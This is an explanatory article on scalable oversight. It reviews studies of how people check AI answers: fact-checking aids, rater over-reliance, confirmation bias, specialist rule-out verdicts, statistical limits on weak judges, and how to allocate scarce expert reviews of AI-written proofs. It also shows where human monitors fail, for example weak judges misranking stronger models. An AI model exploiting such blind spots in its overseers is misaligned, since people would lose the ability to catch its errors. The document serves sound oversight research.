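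Jain and colleagues then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. Search results with selected quotations raised individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the AI's own verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's explanation and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters relied on it too much and were significantly less accurate than unassisted raters. Showing two opposing arguments made no significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong.

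Using the majority verdict of raters who saw the quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unassisted raters reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the improvement, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

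For the twelve-page proof, an assistant could find the theorem in a cited paper and show it next to the lemma that relies on it, without saying whether the two match. The undergraduate would then have to compare them instead of accepting the assistant's opinion. The comparison would expose a citation to an unrelated paper, but an undergraduate who can't tell whether two differently worded lemmas are equivalent would still be guessing.

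Routing by confidence may also work less well on other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. It raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence didn't help identify them, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right.

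Xu and colleagues also had a model split difficult questions into subtasks and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but failed on questions about whether an AI was being deceptive. They suspect that the subtasks covered the conversation's topic but not the deception.

### When research makes people more confident in a wrong answer

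Jain and colleagues' raters could often find the relevant fact online. *Confirmation bias* used harder questions. In its main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

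People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people who accepted all its answers without research would have done about as well.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding nothing is a reason to be slightly more confident, but only if the search would probably have exposed a wrong answer. Suppose that 75% of answers are right and that 20 minutes of research exposes one wrong answer in five. A search that finds nothing should raise confidence only from 75% to about 79%. Average confidence across all the wrong answers, including the exposed ones, should fall to about 63%, but the participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose.

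The list could have helped more if its questions had been better. Experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's questions about its own wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A newer model might write better questions, but someone would have to test whether they helped.

In an earlier experiment, 192 people discussed questions with a language model before answering. Half first saw arguments for both answers. They were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone (75%). The other half saw no such arguments and were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. A longer version of *Confirmation bias* adds that showing both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. Showing both arguments may be worth pursuing, although overall people did no better than if they had simply accepted the model's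 answers.

These results seem to conflict with a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the conversations from that experiment. On a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest among people who had not consulted it. People may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer otherwise.

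That strategy can be more accurate than either partner alone without anyone checking anything. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the rest, together they get 82.5%. But the advantage disappears as the model learns what the person knows. The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear in a reading task, where people had too little time to find the answer themselves. For the twelve-page proof, the undergraduate doesn't know the answer, so the strategy would mean accepting whatever the model wrote.

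### Specialists who can only rule things out

A question may cross so many fields that no single expert can answer it, but several experts can each rule out some wrong answers, like the cardiologist who can only rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, which gave that example, works out how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such verdicts.

Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer from their field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the developer knows the answer. Usually the specialist says no, which rules out one option.

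If the AI system chose the right answer, it avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. If it chose a wrong one, there is a $1/(K-1)$ chance that it chose the ruled-out option, because the developer picked the specialist at random. Let $A$ be the system's accuracy and $q$ the share of these questions on which it avoided the ruled-out option. Then

$$1 - q = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

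For example, suppose specialists rule out one of the four options on each of 300 questions without knowing the right answer to any of them, and the AI system chose the ruled-out option on 20. Then $q$ = 280/300, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.933 − 2 = 80%.

Each negative verdict contains less information than a full answer, so the developer needs more of them. To match the precision of $n$ full answers takes

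$$\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right) n$$

negative verdicts. With four options and 80% accuracy, that is 3.5 times as many. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 71 times as many.

On a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, accuracy estimates from 300 negative verdicts averaged 77.0%, close to the 78.0% measured with the full answer key. But a single estimate was typically off by about 8 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for one from 300 full answers. Combining negative verdicts with full answers gave a more precise estimate than full answers alone. In another experiment, scores based on negative verdicts guided an automatic search for better ways to combine language models, and the resulting systems outperformed human-designed ones.

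In these experiments, the researchers generated the verdicts from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so every verdict was correct. Real specialists would make mistakes, and the estimate is sensitive to them. With four options and a true accuracy of 80%, the estimate would fall to about 73% if specialists wrongly ruled out their own option in a tenth of the cases where it was right.

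The method also measures a system's average accuracy, so it is little help in judging any one answer. In the example with 300 questions, an answer that avoided the ruled-out option would have about an 86% chance of being right, compared with 80% before anyone asked a specialist.

A developer could also divide the checking of a proof by field, although the formula doesn't apply directly because a proof has no list of options. If the twelve-page proof uses one lemma from probability and another from geometry, a specialist in each field could check the lemma from that field. Either specialist could show that the proof fails, and if both lemmas hold, the undergraduate's checks of the routine steps become more useful. Someone would also have to check that the two parts fit together, for example that the geometric lemma provides what the probabilistic one assumes.

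### How far cheap verdicts stretch expert reviews

If experts have time to review only a sample, the developer can try to learn more from it by combining their verdicts with those of less expert raters. Suppose the undergraduate judges 1,000 proofs and approves 86% of them. Experts review a random 100 of them and find that the undergraduate's approval rate on those is 6 percentage points higher than the share that are right. Subtracting the 6 points gives an estimate that 80% of the 1,000 proofs are right.

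Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much expert labour such corrections can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the cheap verdicts and the experts' verdicts, the cheap ones can multiply the effective number of expert reviews by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

however many cheap verdicts there are. They then proved that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it is judging. In that case the factor is at most 2, so the developer still needs at least half as many expert reviews as before.

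The saving is often much smaller. The undergraduate who approves 90% of right proofs and 70% of wrong ones judges 78% of proofs correctly, slightly less than the 80% that are right, so the limit applies. The undergraduate's verdicts have a correlation of only about 0.23 with the truth, so even an unlimited number of them would make 100 expert reviews worth about 106. The checks described earlier, which fail 40% of wrong proofs and 2% of right ones, have a correlation of about 0.52 with the truth and would make 100 expert reviews worth about 136.

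In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with language models as judges, the factor almost always stayed below 2, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged. The clearest exception was when leading models judged a much weaker one. The proof assumes that experts review a random sample and that judging is about as hard as the task. The saving can be larger if judging is much easier, as when a grader has a reference answer.

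Without the experts' correction, a weak judge can even reverse a ranking of superhuman models, so a developer could choose the worst one. Suppose a judge grades answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, and every model being tested is right whenever the judge is. A model then disagrees with the judge only when the model is right and the judge is wrong, so the best model disagrees most often and gets the lowest score.

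### Spending 25 expert reviews

So far the experts' job has been to measure how often a model is right. A developer may also want them to find and remove wrong proofs, perhaps before publishing a set of results or training on it. Cheap verdicts are more useful for this than for measurement, because the developer can use them to remove some wrong proofs without the experts and to choose which others the experts should check.

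Suppose a developer has 100 proofs, 20 of them wrong, and can pay for 25 expert reviews. If the developer picks 25 at random and the experts make no mistakes, they will find 5 wrong proofs on average.

If the undergraduate runs the easy checks first, 8 of the 20 wrong proofs fail, along with 1.6 of the 80 right ones. The developer discards these and asks the experts to review 25 of the remaining 90.4. About 13% of those are wrong, so the experts find another 3.3. That removes 11.3 wrong proofs, more than twice as many as without the undergraduate's checks, for the same expert time. Most of the 11.3 fail those checks, so no expert reviews them.

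The developer could use the 25 reviews in other ways:

| How the developer uses the reviews | Wrong proofs removed | Right proofs lost | Share of remaining proofs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random proofs, no checks | 5.0 | 0 | 84% |
| Discard failed proofs, review 25 of the rest | 11.3 | 1.6 | 90% |
| Have experts confirm the failures, then review others | 10.0 | 0 | 89% |
| Discard failures, then start with proofs the undergraduate doubts | 13.0 | 1.6 | 92% |
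| Discard failures, review only the hard parts of 50 proofs | 14.6 | 1.6 | 94% |

Having experts confirm the failures makes sense if correct proofs are valuable. It saves the 1.6 correct proofs, but the experts find about 1.3 fewer wrong ones.

The fourth row also uses the undergraduate's overall opinion. The undergraduate's approval was only weak evidence that a proof was correct, but the experts can still use the opinion to choose which proofs to read first. The undergraduate would reject about 11 of the 90 proofs that passed the checks, and nearly a third of the rejected proofs would be wrong. This assumes that the undergraduate's doubts are independent of the checks. If both respond to the same faults, the doubts will add less information.

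The last row assumes that an expert needs only half as long per proof because the undergraduate has already checked the routine steps. The First Proof referees' experience suggests that this could work, since AI solutions tended to spell out the routine parts and cover the difficult ones only briefly. But the expert would rely on the undergraduate's check of the routine steps, so any error the undergraduate missed in them would go uncorrected.

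All five rows also depend on the experts being right. If the proofs were so advanced that experts approved 70% of the wrong ones, as the undergraduate does, the 25 reviews in the second row would find only one wrong proof instead of 3.3. The easy checks would still remove 8 wrong proofs if they worked as well on such advanced proofs.

Sending experts the most suspicious proofs also makes it harder to tell how often the model is wrong, because the reviewed proofs no longer represent the rest. To estimate the error rate, a developer has to send experts some randomly chosen proofs too, and 25 wouldn't be enough for a precise estimate. If experts found errors in 5 of 25 random proofs, the model's true error rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 39%.
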